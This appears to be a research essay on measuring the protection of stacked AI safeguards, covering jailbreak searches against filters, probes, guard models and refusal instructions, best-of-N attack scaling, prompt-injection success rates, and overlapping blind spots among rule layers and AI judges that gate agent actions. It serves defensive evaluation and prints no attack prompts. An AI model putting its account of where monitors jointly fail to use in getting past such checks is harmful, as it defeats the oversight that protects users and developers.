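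The seven safeguards include the filter for odd-looking text and the guard model. Another filter flags anomalous tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) without using a model. Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the protected model's internal activity, one early in the network and one midway through. The sixth safeguard is an instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The last sends the model four copies of the prompt with some characters altered, sorts the replies into refusals and answers, and returns a reply from the larger group.

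An automated search attacked each safeguard separately and wrote a different prompt for each, so comparing the results does not measure how often one prompt gets past both. Suppose the search finds a way past a filter for 70 of the 100 requests, and a way past a classifier for the same 70. Each safeguard might still catch every prompt written for the other, and then no prompt would get past both. The comparison shows which requests are vulnerable, but the formula for joint rates requires testing both safeguards on the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described safeguards as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

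They therefore collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. That made 800 prompts, and they ran every safeguard on all of them. On Vicuna-7B the results were:

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Attack success | Phi with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 73.5% | |
| **Filter for odd-looking text** | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
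| **Early probe** | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| **Anomalous-token filter** | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| **Middle probe** | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| **Refusal instruction** | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| **Altered copies** | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| **Guard model** | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The filter for odd-looking text and the early probe blocked nothing. Both passed on the model's own reply to all 800 prompts, so each had a phi of 1.000 with the other and with no safeguard at all. Someone who saw only the phi between the two would wrongly conclude that they share a blind spot.

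Phi in this experiment compares which attacks succeed under one safeguard with which succeed under another. Two of the safeguards never return a block verdict, so verdicts alone could not cover all seven. Attack success also depends on the model's own refusals, so two safeguards that do nothing will agree perfectly. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had used verdicts for the two inert safeguards, phi would have been undefined, because verdicts that never vary can't be correlated.

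Their remedy is to score the undefended model on the same prompts and treat its results as another column. A safeguard whose phi with that column is close to 1 has hardly changed the outcomes, and its overlap with other safeguards mostly reflects the model. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one of the two safeguards changed how the model generated its reply, and the pair's phi was within 0.040 of the smaller of the two safeguards' phis with the undefended model. Most of the pairwise figures therefore added almost no information beyond each safeguard's phi with the undefended model.

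The guard model's phi of 0.071 is the highest possible when 1.4% of attacks succeed with the guard and 73.5% succeed without it. Every attack that succeeded despite the guard therefore also succeeded against the undefended model, so the low phi is not evidence of near-independence. The guard is useful because it lets so few attacks through, which also keeps its phi low.

Interpreting a high block rate also requires the undefended column. On Llama-2-7B, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi with the undefended model was 0.965 because almost none of those prompts would have succeeded without it. The anomalous-token filter blocked only 295, but its phi was lower, at 0.520, because it stopped prompts that would have worked. A developer who ranked the two by block rate would have wrongly chosen the probe.

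Excluding the guard model, prompts on Vicuna-7B succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were written to beat and 69.5% of the time against the others. The gap is probably small because four of the seven safeguards barely changed anything, so the search had little to adapt to, although a small gap would normally suggest that attacks transfer well between safeguards.

The shared-prompt results come from a single replicate, so nobody knows how much they would vary if Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attacks. They also depend on the settings, because four of the safeguards use a threshold that blocks only 1% of ordinary instructions. A stricter setting would block more attacks but also more harmless requests. Scoring the undefended model is still worthwhile and adds little work. The full grid for one model took 6,400 replies, including 800 from the undefended model, while the searches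 that produced the prompts evaluated 1.73 million candidates over three replicates.

Even a complete grid tests each safeguard on the original prompt, while a deployed stack runs them in sequence. The refusal instruction changes the context in which the model reads a request, and the altered copies replace the prompt, so later layers may receive input that the test didn't include. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked assembled stacks, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements had implied. The attacks in a grid are also fixed in advance, and Yang warns developers facing an adaptive attacker not to treat a layer count near 2 as protection against attacks aimed at what both layers miss.

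## The case for attacking the assembled stack

A grid uses prompts written in advance, but a blocked attacker can write another prompt and try it against all the layers at once. Some layers also change what later ones receive. For these reasons, Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that a stack has "no measured robustness" if its developer tested the layers only one at a time.

### Shared vulnerability, joint bypass and stack success

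Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three numbers that testers often confuse. Shared vulnerability is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker can beat each layer separately, using a different prompt for each layer. The joint bypass rate is the number a grid gives. Stack success is the attack success rate against the assembled stack.

None of them determines another. The table below counts requests, out of 100, in four invented cases, each with two layers and a model that answers every request that reaches it.

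| | Beaten separately at both layers | One tested prompt beats both | Attack on the pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incompatible prompts** | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Combinable prompts** | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| **Rewriting layer** | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| **Unlucky searches** | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The prompts that beat each layer can be incompatible. If a filter lets through only fluent text and a classifier lets through only garbled text, an attacker can beat either one alone on 70 requests, but together they stop every request because no prompt is both fluent and garbled.

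When prompts can be combined, those written for one layer again fail against the other, but an attacker who faces both layers finds new wording that bypasses both. Testing the old prompts could not have revealed this, because the successful prompts had not been written yet.

With a rewriting layer first, 70 prompts get past both layers when each layer reads the original text. In the stack, the second layer reads the rewritten prompts and blocks them.

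In the last case, the attacker's search happens to beat the filter on 35 requests and the classifier on 35 others, so no request is counted as vulnerable at both layers. But every successful prompt would also have beaten the other layer, so the pair fails on all 70 requests.

### Results for assembled stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put their seven safeguards in a fixed order, with the simple filters first, and ran an automated search against the whole stack. They compared the result with a forecast based on shared vulnerability, the share of requests on which separate attacks had succeeded against every layer. They call this share the intersection. They also attacked the six layers that remained without the guard model, because the guard model blocks so much that any forecast near zero would look correct.

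Each figure for an assembled stack comes from 300 attempts:

| | Attack success against the stack | Forecast by intersection | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B, six layers** | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| **Vicuna-7B, seven layers** | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| **Llama-2-7B, six layers** | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| **Llama-2-7B, seven layers** | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

On Vicuna-7B, attack success against the six layers together was ten percentage points higher than forecast (p = 0.0018, the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal). The altered copies were the best single layer, and adding the other five lowered attack success by 7.4 points instead of the forecast 17.4. On Llama-2-7B, attack success against the full stack was almost five times the forecast and no lower than with the refusal instruction alone.

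The seven-layer comparisons are inconclusive because the stack's results and the forecast differ by only two attempts out of 300 on Vicuna-7B and by one on Llama-2-7B.

Multiplying the six single-layer success rates on Vicuna-7B gives about 14%, a quarter of the measured rate. Most of the error comes from counting the model's own refusals six times. Counting them once and multiplying only the proportional change each layer makes gives about 64%, which is slightly too high. But this was an easy case for multiplication, because five of the six layers hardly changed the success rate.

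The intersection has a flaw of its own, which makes the ten-point gap hard to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a pair made of the filter for odd-looking text and the anomalous-token filter. Together, these had blocked 7 of the 800 shared prompts, so the pair offers almost no protection. Yet attack success against the pair was about seven points above the forecast, a gap that interaction between the layers could hardly explain. The search is partly random, so two runs succeed on somewhat different requests, and counting only the requests that succeed in both lowers the forecast.

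The formula for joint rates gives an estimate of this effect's size. Against unprotected Vicuna-7B, one run succeeds on 74% of requests, and the phi between two runs is 0.62. Both runs should therefore succeed on about 67% of requests, a drop of seven points even with no safeguard present. The gaps for the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked were similar, between 6.7 and 8.7 points, so they are weak evidence that layers interact. The six-layer forecast requires six runs to succeed, which lowers it further, so some unknown part of the ten-point gap is also noise. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer who used the intersection would have underestimated the stack's bypass rate.

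The result doesn't show that a grid would have failed too. Among these six layers, the altered copies had the lowest attack success on the 800 shared prompts, at 57.0%, so a grid would have estimated at most 57.0% for all six together. The measured figure was 57.3%. The grid covers only one run and the prompts were written for many different targets, so the two figures may be close by coincidence.

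Harmless prompts give cleaner evidence of interaction because no search is involved. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to each of the seven layers around Vicuna-7B separately, then to the assembled stack. Sixty were refused by at least one layer alone. In all three runs, the stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two layers that change what the model reads, the refusal instruction and the altered copies. The interaction made this stack stricter and may also have stopped some attacks, so layers that interact don't always weaken each other.

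Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations from a pool of 15 defences as working pipelines, with a fixed number of attempts for each kind of attack. One pair of input classifiers reduced attack success by 82.3%, and a pair of output classifiers by 83.7%. Multiplying the remaining 17.7% and 16.3% predicts that 2.9% would remain with both pairs installed, but 5.4% remained in the test. The figures are averages over five attack methods and two models, so the product is only a rough guide, but this comparison doesn't depend on intersecting the results of separate searches.

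Luo and Han chose attack methods for their success against unprotected models and did not adapt them to the pipelines. Attacks designed for a pipeline can succeed far more often. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) reached 71% attack success against a classifier pipeline, on the same set of requests where earlier attacks had reached 0%.

### One stack, several attack success rates

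The guard model was the only one of the seven safeguards that seemed to work well on Vicuna-7B, where it cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a second automated attack method, and 19% of the attacks succeeded despite the guard.

A larger search effort can't explain this. The second method tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, against 720 for the first, and succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, much less often than the first. The guard lowered the second method's success rate by about three percentage points and the first's by 71. Of the 300 attempts with each method, 55 got past the guard only with the second method and 6 only with the first.

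The ranking of the layers also changed. The refusal instruction was useless against the first method, with 75% attack success, but it was the best layer against the second, with 7%. A developer who tested with only one method would have kept a different safeguard depending on the method. The 2.3% for the seven-layer stack also comes from the first method, and the guard model provided nearly all of that protection.

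The layer's effect also depends on the model it protects. On the prompts written against unprotected Vicuna-7B, the altered copies lowered attack success from 76% to 54%. The same layer with the same settings did not help Llama-2-7B, where success was 15% without it and 17% with it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a rate describes a stack, an attacker and a model together, and can't be interpreted if any of the three is missing. This applies to every way of estimating a stack's protection, including attacking the assembled stack. It is a particular problem for estimates that combine published rates, because vendors of different filters have rarely tested them with the same attacks on the same model.

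### Repeated attempts

A tester also has to decide how many times the attacker may try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

At a 0.1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% over 1,000 attempts to 95% over 3,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% success rate that grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. An attack success rate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

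The formula can also be used to value a layer by how much it increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. That number is 1/p on average, so adding a layer multiplies it by one divided by the layer's conditional bypass rate. As *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out, the number of attacks needed grows exponentially with the number of independent defences. For example, each independent layer that misses 10% of attacks means an attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

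Overlapping layers add much less protection. If an attacker drew actions at random from Yang's 560, getting one past Haiku would take about 9 attempts on average. Adding Opus raises this to about 19, and adding Sonnet raises it only to about 22.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. Most published measurements concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% and 99%.

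The likely reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. The easy ones fall within a few attempts, and the attacker spends the rest on cases that almost never give way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by giving each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For a large number of attempts N, they derive:

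success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

The constants C and α depend on how the success rates are spread, and success grows faster when α is larger. After 100 attempts on each request, a version of this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

Gray Swan's figures can illustrate the curve. The share of cases that resisted fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, so the tenfold increase multiplied it by 0.56. If each further tenfold increase had the same effect, about 21% would resist 1,000 attempts, and the attacker would succeed in the other 79%. This extrapolation doesn't account for learning between attempts, so an attacker who learns might do better.

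Attack success rates are only comparable at the same number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays results in which attackers given 15 attempts beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 would hide most of the difference. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt can misidentify the most dangerous method.

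Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, and none succeeded when the model answered each one once. When it answered each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them.

Safeguards may slow this growth without stopping it. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface had succeeded after 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

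### What whole-stack tests cost and miss

Cost limits how many assembled stacks anyone can attack. Luo and Han call testing all their attacks against all their defences "prohibitively expensive". They instead picked the best defences for each stage and combined them. They admit that this finds the best pipeline overall only if the stages are independent, since two defences that look mediocre alone might work well together.

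In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concedes that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and recommends testing components separately and then combining the results. The underlying paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), shows how this could work for account bans. Its hypothetical developer does not ban the red team (people paid to attack the system) during testing, because bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and make the results vary more.

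The developer therefore lets testers continue, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long an attacker would need to get around a ban. The resulting curve shows how many harmful requests each tester fulfilled in a given amount of time, including the time added for bans.

This method adds hours, while the other calculations multiply rates. It also tests the model's refusals and the classifiers together in the main test, so it separates only the parts that don't judge individual prompts. But the addition is accurate only if getting around a ban takes the same time whatever the attacker is doing, which is also an independence assumption.

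A whole-stack test is also limited by the skill of its testers, since a better attacker could achieve more. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the red team is more competent on average than the attackers the safeguards must stop, who in their example are novices with less than $30,000. The assumption is reasonable for novices but would be much harder to defend for a well-funded group.

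Willison (2026) describes a case where people emailed an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

Reporting the testers' effort makes their skill more visible. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, a difference that would be hidden if AISI reported only whether it had found a jailbreak.

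Another objection is that one success rate for the stack does not identify the layer that needs work. A developer can find out by removing a layer and attacking the stack again. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model, attack success on Vicuna-7B rose from 2.3% to 57.3%. But each removal requires another full round of attacks, which a grid avoids. Even Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend keeping the single-layer tests, because these take little work and show which layers have any effect. They object only to combining the results into an estimate for the stack.

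Finally, the test may find no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tried. A result of zero gives only a statistical upper bound on the true bypass rate, and two stacks that both score zero can't be ranked.

Researchers have got around this and obtained a measurable rate by attacking systems weaker than the one a developer would most want to know about. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the strongest layer. Luo and Han found that attacks on the most advanced commercial models almost never succeeded in trial runs, so they chose their defences using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are much easier to attack. They then tested their recommended pipelines on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the pipelines still reduced attack success by 85%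 to 100%.

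## Do different kinds of safeguard fail on different inputs?

Multiplying per-layer bypass rates gives the correct rate for the whole stack only if bypassing one safeguard doesn't change the probability of bypassing the next. Engineers tested this assumption on ordinary software long before guard models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

For an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson gave the same requirements document to 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program also had to report 240 intermediate results, and it failed a test if any of its 241 answers differed from those of a reference program. The students worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart.

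Most of the programs were very reliable. Across a million tests, six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

The same counts show how much a second program would help in a system that fails only when both programs fail. An average single program failed on 698 tests and an average pair failed together on 13, so the second program removed about 98% of the failures. But multiplying the two programs' failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, would have badly underestimated the system's failure rate, since it predicts 0.4 joint failures for an average pair, about 36 times too few.

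In one of the shared mistakes, students forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed those 37.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point.

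The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, since each program had to pass only 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs. The acceptance tests only weeded out unusable programs, and each program got different inputs so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments at UCLA, Avizienis's university, although Knight and Leveson concede that those test cases may have been deliberately hard.

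Another complaint was that a six-page specification left little room for variety. A later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that the extra pages specified algorithms and intermediate values, which made the programs more alike. They quoted the UCLA team's admission that part of its specification was too detailed.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if three programs vote and two of them give different wrong answers, the vote doesn't produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no usable answer has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to a safeguard stack, because a layer can be bypassed only by letting the attack through, so two bypassed layers can't give different wrong answers.

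The critics' main evidence was that their own experiments had produced different results. But the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not joint failures. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test independence, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had set. Their 27 programs also did the same job and were written in the same programming language from the same specification. The experiment therefore shows that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent, but it can't show how often two safeguards fail together when they work in different ways.

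It also leaves open how the overlap changes as the components improve. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compared single programs with majority votes among three. In the 1986 data, the vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed about 650 times less often. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor faults the testers simulated.

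Littlewood and his co-authors then removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7, then rose above 40. In the NASA data, the gain tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. If one of two safeguards is improved after their overlap is measured, we can't assume that the old measurement still applies.

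### Antivirus engines from different vendors

Antivirus engines are closer to AI safeguards, because they detect hostile input and any one of them can block it. Two studies compared many vendors' engines on the same malware. Both collected samples with honeypots, which are decoy machines left open to attack, and resubmitted them daily to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of engines. The studies tested only the signature-based part of each product, which recognises malware from known patterns.

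*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used malware from 2008. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with samples from August 2012. Both excluded antivirus engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, because adding a second engine to a very bad one would make diversity look better than it is.

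| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples** | 1,599 | 922 |
| **Engines kept** | 26 of 32 | 35 of 42 |
| **Single engines that caught everything** | None | None |
| **Pairs that caught everything** | 25% | Under 12% |
| **Triples that caught everything** | 52% | Under 24% |
| **Most engines to miss one sample on one day** | 14 | 31 |

Pairs were clearly better than single engines in both studies. In the earlier study, every pair missed less than 1% of submissions, while ten of the 26 engines missed more than 1% on their own.

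Neither team tested independence directly, but the last row of the table shows that the 2012 engines did not fail independently. Each of the 35 engines missed at most 1.3% of submissions. If their failures had been independent, the chance of even ten engines missing the same submission anywhere in the study would have been below one in a million, but 31 engines missed the same one.

The share of perfect pairs is a poor guide to the joint bypass rate because it depends on how many samples the testers collected. The share of perfect combinations also rises quickly as engines are added, for a reason that has little to do with independence. In the 2008 data, the share of combinations that missed something fell from 75% for pairs to about 1% for groups of eight and 0.1% for groups of ten. Bishop and colleagues found that this was faster than a simple exponential decline but had no firm explanation.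 Choosing from a fixed list of engines would produce such a curve by itself. If a sample gets past 14 of the 26 engines, two engines picked at random both miss it 28% of the time, ten all miss it about 0.02% of the time, and fifteen can't all miss it because only 14 do.

Combining vendors also shortened exposure, which a single conditional rate doesn't measure. Signature engines usually catch up with new malware once the vendor has written a signature, so a computer running two engines is exposed only until the faster vendor writes one. Even for the hardest 10% of the 2008 samples, the engines differed in what they missed and for how long. The overlap between two engines' misses can therefore change from day to day. It can also grow, because some engines stopped detecting malware they had caught earlier. Cukier and colleagues counted 139 samples on which one engine had regressed.

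The studies leave the same gap as the 1986 experiment. The engines came from different companies, but they all looked for known patterns.

### A rule layer and four AI judges

The rules and AI judges in Yang's study of agent actions differ much more. The rules search an action's text for patterns, while a judge rates the action on five kinds of risk and then chooses whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a human reviewer.

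The test set contains 1,119 actions, of which 560 carry the label "block", 180 "warn" and 379 "allow". They come from three collections:

- 300 actions on which the developers had tuned the rules.
- 630 actions that the same project wrote later. When one of these exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action in the set.
- 189 actions involving cloud accounts, databases, software packages and similar subjects, which the default rules don't target. A language model helped to write them and a person outside the project relabelled them without seeing the original labels. Yang discarded the cases on which the two labels differed, so the ambiguous ones are missing.

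Yang also developed the rule layer, and nobody adapted the actions to get past any of the gates.

The main results use the stricter scoring, which counts an action sent to a human reviewer as missed. This raises Haiku's misses from 59 to 76 and GPT-5.5's from 8 to 55. The expected counts in the table come from multiplying the two layers' miss rates.

| Pair | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers |
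|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules and GPT-5.5** | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 |
| **Rules and Haiku** | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 |
| **Rules and Opus** | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |
| **Rules and Sonnet** | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 |
| **Haiku and Opus** | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| **Haiku and Sonnet** | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 |
| **Opus and Sonnet** | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 |
| **GPT-5.5 and Haiku** | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 |
| **GPT-5.5 and Opus** | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 |
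| **GPT-5.5 and Sonnet** | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 |

The last column uses the layer count described earlier. Any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Total overlap would have given both kinds of pair counts between 1.0 and 1.2, so unequal miss rates don't explain the difference. All six pairs of judges overlapped by more than chance could explain. None of the four pairs that included the rules did, although that doesn't prove the rules and the judges are independent.

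Adding the rules to a panel of three judges stopped many more dangerous actions than adding a fourth judge. The three Claude judges together let through 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge stopped 13 of those 32, while adding the rules instead stopped 28. Yang repeated this with each possible panel of three judges. Across the four panels, the rules stopped 86 leaked actions and a fourth judge stopped 22. Yet the rules and an average judge have almost the same miss rate when tested alone (13.9% and 13.3%), so a developer who compared only those rates would see no reason to prefer the rules.

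### What pooling the collections hides

The expected and actual counts for the rules match partly because of how the three collections happen to combine. The rules missed most often on the cloud collection, where the Claude judges did comparatively well. This lowers the pooled overlap, even if the rules and the judges tend to miss the same actions within a collection.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Yang calculated odds ratios for the pooled data and then again comparing actions only within each collection, counting actions sent to a reviewer as caught. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. For the four pairs that include the rules, the pooled odds ratios range from 0.7 to 2.2, and the within-collection ones from 1.7 to 4.0. None of these is statistically distinguishable from 1, because so few actions got past both layers, but all four rose when the comparison was made within collections.

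In the collection of 630 actions, which has the most dangerous ones, the rules and a judge were worth between 1.66 and 1.82 layers. These figures imply that the number of actions both missed was roughly twice what multiplying their miss rates predicts. The judges overlapped more with one another, at 1.24 to 1.46 layers. But when each collection is analyzed separately, nearly all the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the clear separation in the pooled data depends on having all 560 actions.

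Different kinds of safeguard can also raise false alarms on the same harmless actions. Across 246 such actions, the rules and a judge model from DeepSeek each raised 17 false alarms. Six false alarms were on the same actions, compared with about one expected by chance, and all six actions were commands that resembled data theft or probing. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so the overlap may be specific to the DeepSeek model.

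### Judges from different vendors

If judges fail on the same inputs because they come from the same company, a developer could fix this by using judges from several companies. The first results look slightly encouraging. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. But GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version or settings, and a difference in how the verdicts were collected could explain a gap that small.

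The DeepSeek judge gives a cleaner comparison, because Yang recorded which model answered every request. It judged the 431 dangerous actions in two of the three collections. Each pairing of DeepSeek with one of the other four judges was worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as two judges from one vendor. The pairing with GPT-5.5, which comes from an unrelated company, was worth 1.26. DeepSeek with the rules was worth 1.83. Pairing judges from different vendors therefore brought no clear gain over pairing judges from one vendor, but pairing a judge with the rules did.

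Research on language models in other roles points the same way. Yang cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different vendors give the same wrong answer to most of the questions that both get wrong. This is evidence of shared mistakes, but it isn't a conditional bypass rate, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. Measuring agreement this way would be uninformative for safeguards, since two judges that both miss an attack have necessarily made the same mistake.

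Yang reports that Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the more errors two models share, the worse one is at overseeing the other. If a stack's judge and agent are similar models, the agent may propose a dangerous action because it doesn't recognise the danger, and the judge may miss it too. Yang's study couldn't detect this, because people and language models wrote the actions in advance and no agent chose them.

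In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges overlapped so much that they were worth two independent votes. Yang's four judges were worth 1.65 layers. These figures can't be compared directly, because Kohli's panel combines its votes, whereas any one judge in Yang's stack can block. Both are much smaller than the number of judges.

Judges that differ only in vendor therefore provide little diversity. They may still be worth adding, since GPT-5.5 stopped 13 extra actions, but multiplying their individual miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often they all miss.

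### Independent layers that add little

A layer can be a poor safeguard even if it fails on different inputs from the other layers. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection, and a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the judge misses, even if its misses were independent of the judge's. A second judge whose misses overlap heavily with the first's can do better if its miss rate is low.

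Yang compared stacks that combine the rules with a judge to stacks of two judges. In the collection of 630 actions, the stack with the rules was significantly better in all 12 comparisons. In the cloud collection, it was better in only one of the 12. The layer count can't show this reversal because it leaves out accuracy. Developers would have to check that a rule layer covers the kinds of action their agent takes before relying on it.

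The cloud rule pack described earlier had the opposite problem. It made the rule layer more accurate but caught only actions that the judges already stopped. If escalations count as catches, the rules' misses in the cloud collection fell from 46 to 29, but the number of actions that both the rules and Sonnet missed stayed at three.

The upgrade also made the two layers look less independent. Both layers still missed the same three attacks, but the rules' miss rate was much lower. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates therefore predicted fewer joint misses than before, and the pair's layer count fell from 1.68 to 1.51. The upgrade neither helped nor hurt, but a developer would have rejected it based on the layer count or welcomed it based on the rules' own miss rate. Counting the leaked actions that the new rules stopped would have been more informative.

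This is a single upgrade involving fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that better rules usually duplicate what the judges do.

### A test set from another team

All three collections come from the project that built the rules. But Yang took the 558 risky commands mentioned earlier from RedCode-Exec, a public set from a different team, leaving out those for which a platform filter had stopped Haiku's response.

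The rules and the three Claude judges each missed between 60% and 77% of the commands. On Yang's scale, where 0 means total overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. On the original 560 actions, the rule-judge pairs scored 0.86 to 1.10 and the judge pairs scored 0.08 to 0.33.

The judges overlapped about as much as before, but the rules and a judge were now only about halfway to independence. The rules and the most accurate judge both missed about 300 inputs, while multiplying their miss rates predicts about 260. As explained earlier, the ratio of actual to predicted joint misses can't be large when both layers miss so much.

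These commands were all dangerous, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and some of the judges were different versions from those in the main study. Still, it is the only test of these layers on material that the project didn't assemble, and it gave the weaker result.

### How far multiplication is justified

Yang describes another paper by Alotaibi, Ahmed and two co-authors, which measured seven layers that work in quite different ways, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. Phi was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs that they could measure. However, every layer in that stack depended on the same protected model, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's later tests showed that phi can then reflect the model's own refusals more than any weakness that the safeguards share. So although these results seem to contradict the idea that unlike mechanisms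 fail separately, they are only weak evidence against multiplying the layers' bypass rates, and they don't support doing so.

That leaves the comparison of rules and judges as the only good evidence for multiplying bypass rates across mechanisms, and it covers only one set of text-matching rules. Nobody has run the same comparison on permission systems, which restrict what an agent can do whatever the command looks like, or on small classifiers trained for one task. Yang's study compares only patterns and chat models, so it can't show how the overlap changes for safeguards that fall between the two.

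Within those limits, multiplying miss rates works best when it is done once, between groups of layers. Under the stricter scoring, 19 of the 560 dangerous actions got past all four judges. Multiplying 19 by the rules' miss rate of 13.9% predicts that 2.6 actions would get past all five layers, and two did. Multiplying all five individual miss rates instead predicts 0.02 actions. Across the four panels of three judges, multiplying each panel's measured leaks by the rules' miss rate predicts 13.7 leaks, and there were 12. So a developer who has measured the overlap among the judges, but has tested the rules only separately, can make a reasonable first estimate of the whole stack's miss rate.

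The estimate should be treated as optimistic. In the largest collection, about twice as many actions got past both the rules and a judge as multiplying their miss rates predicts, and on the other team's commands the two layers were far from independent. A twofold error is tolerable when choosing which layer to add next, but less so when claiming that a system is safe enough to release.

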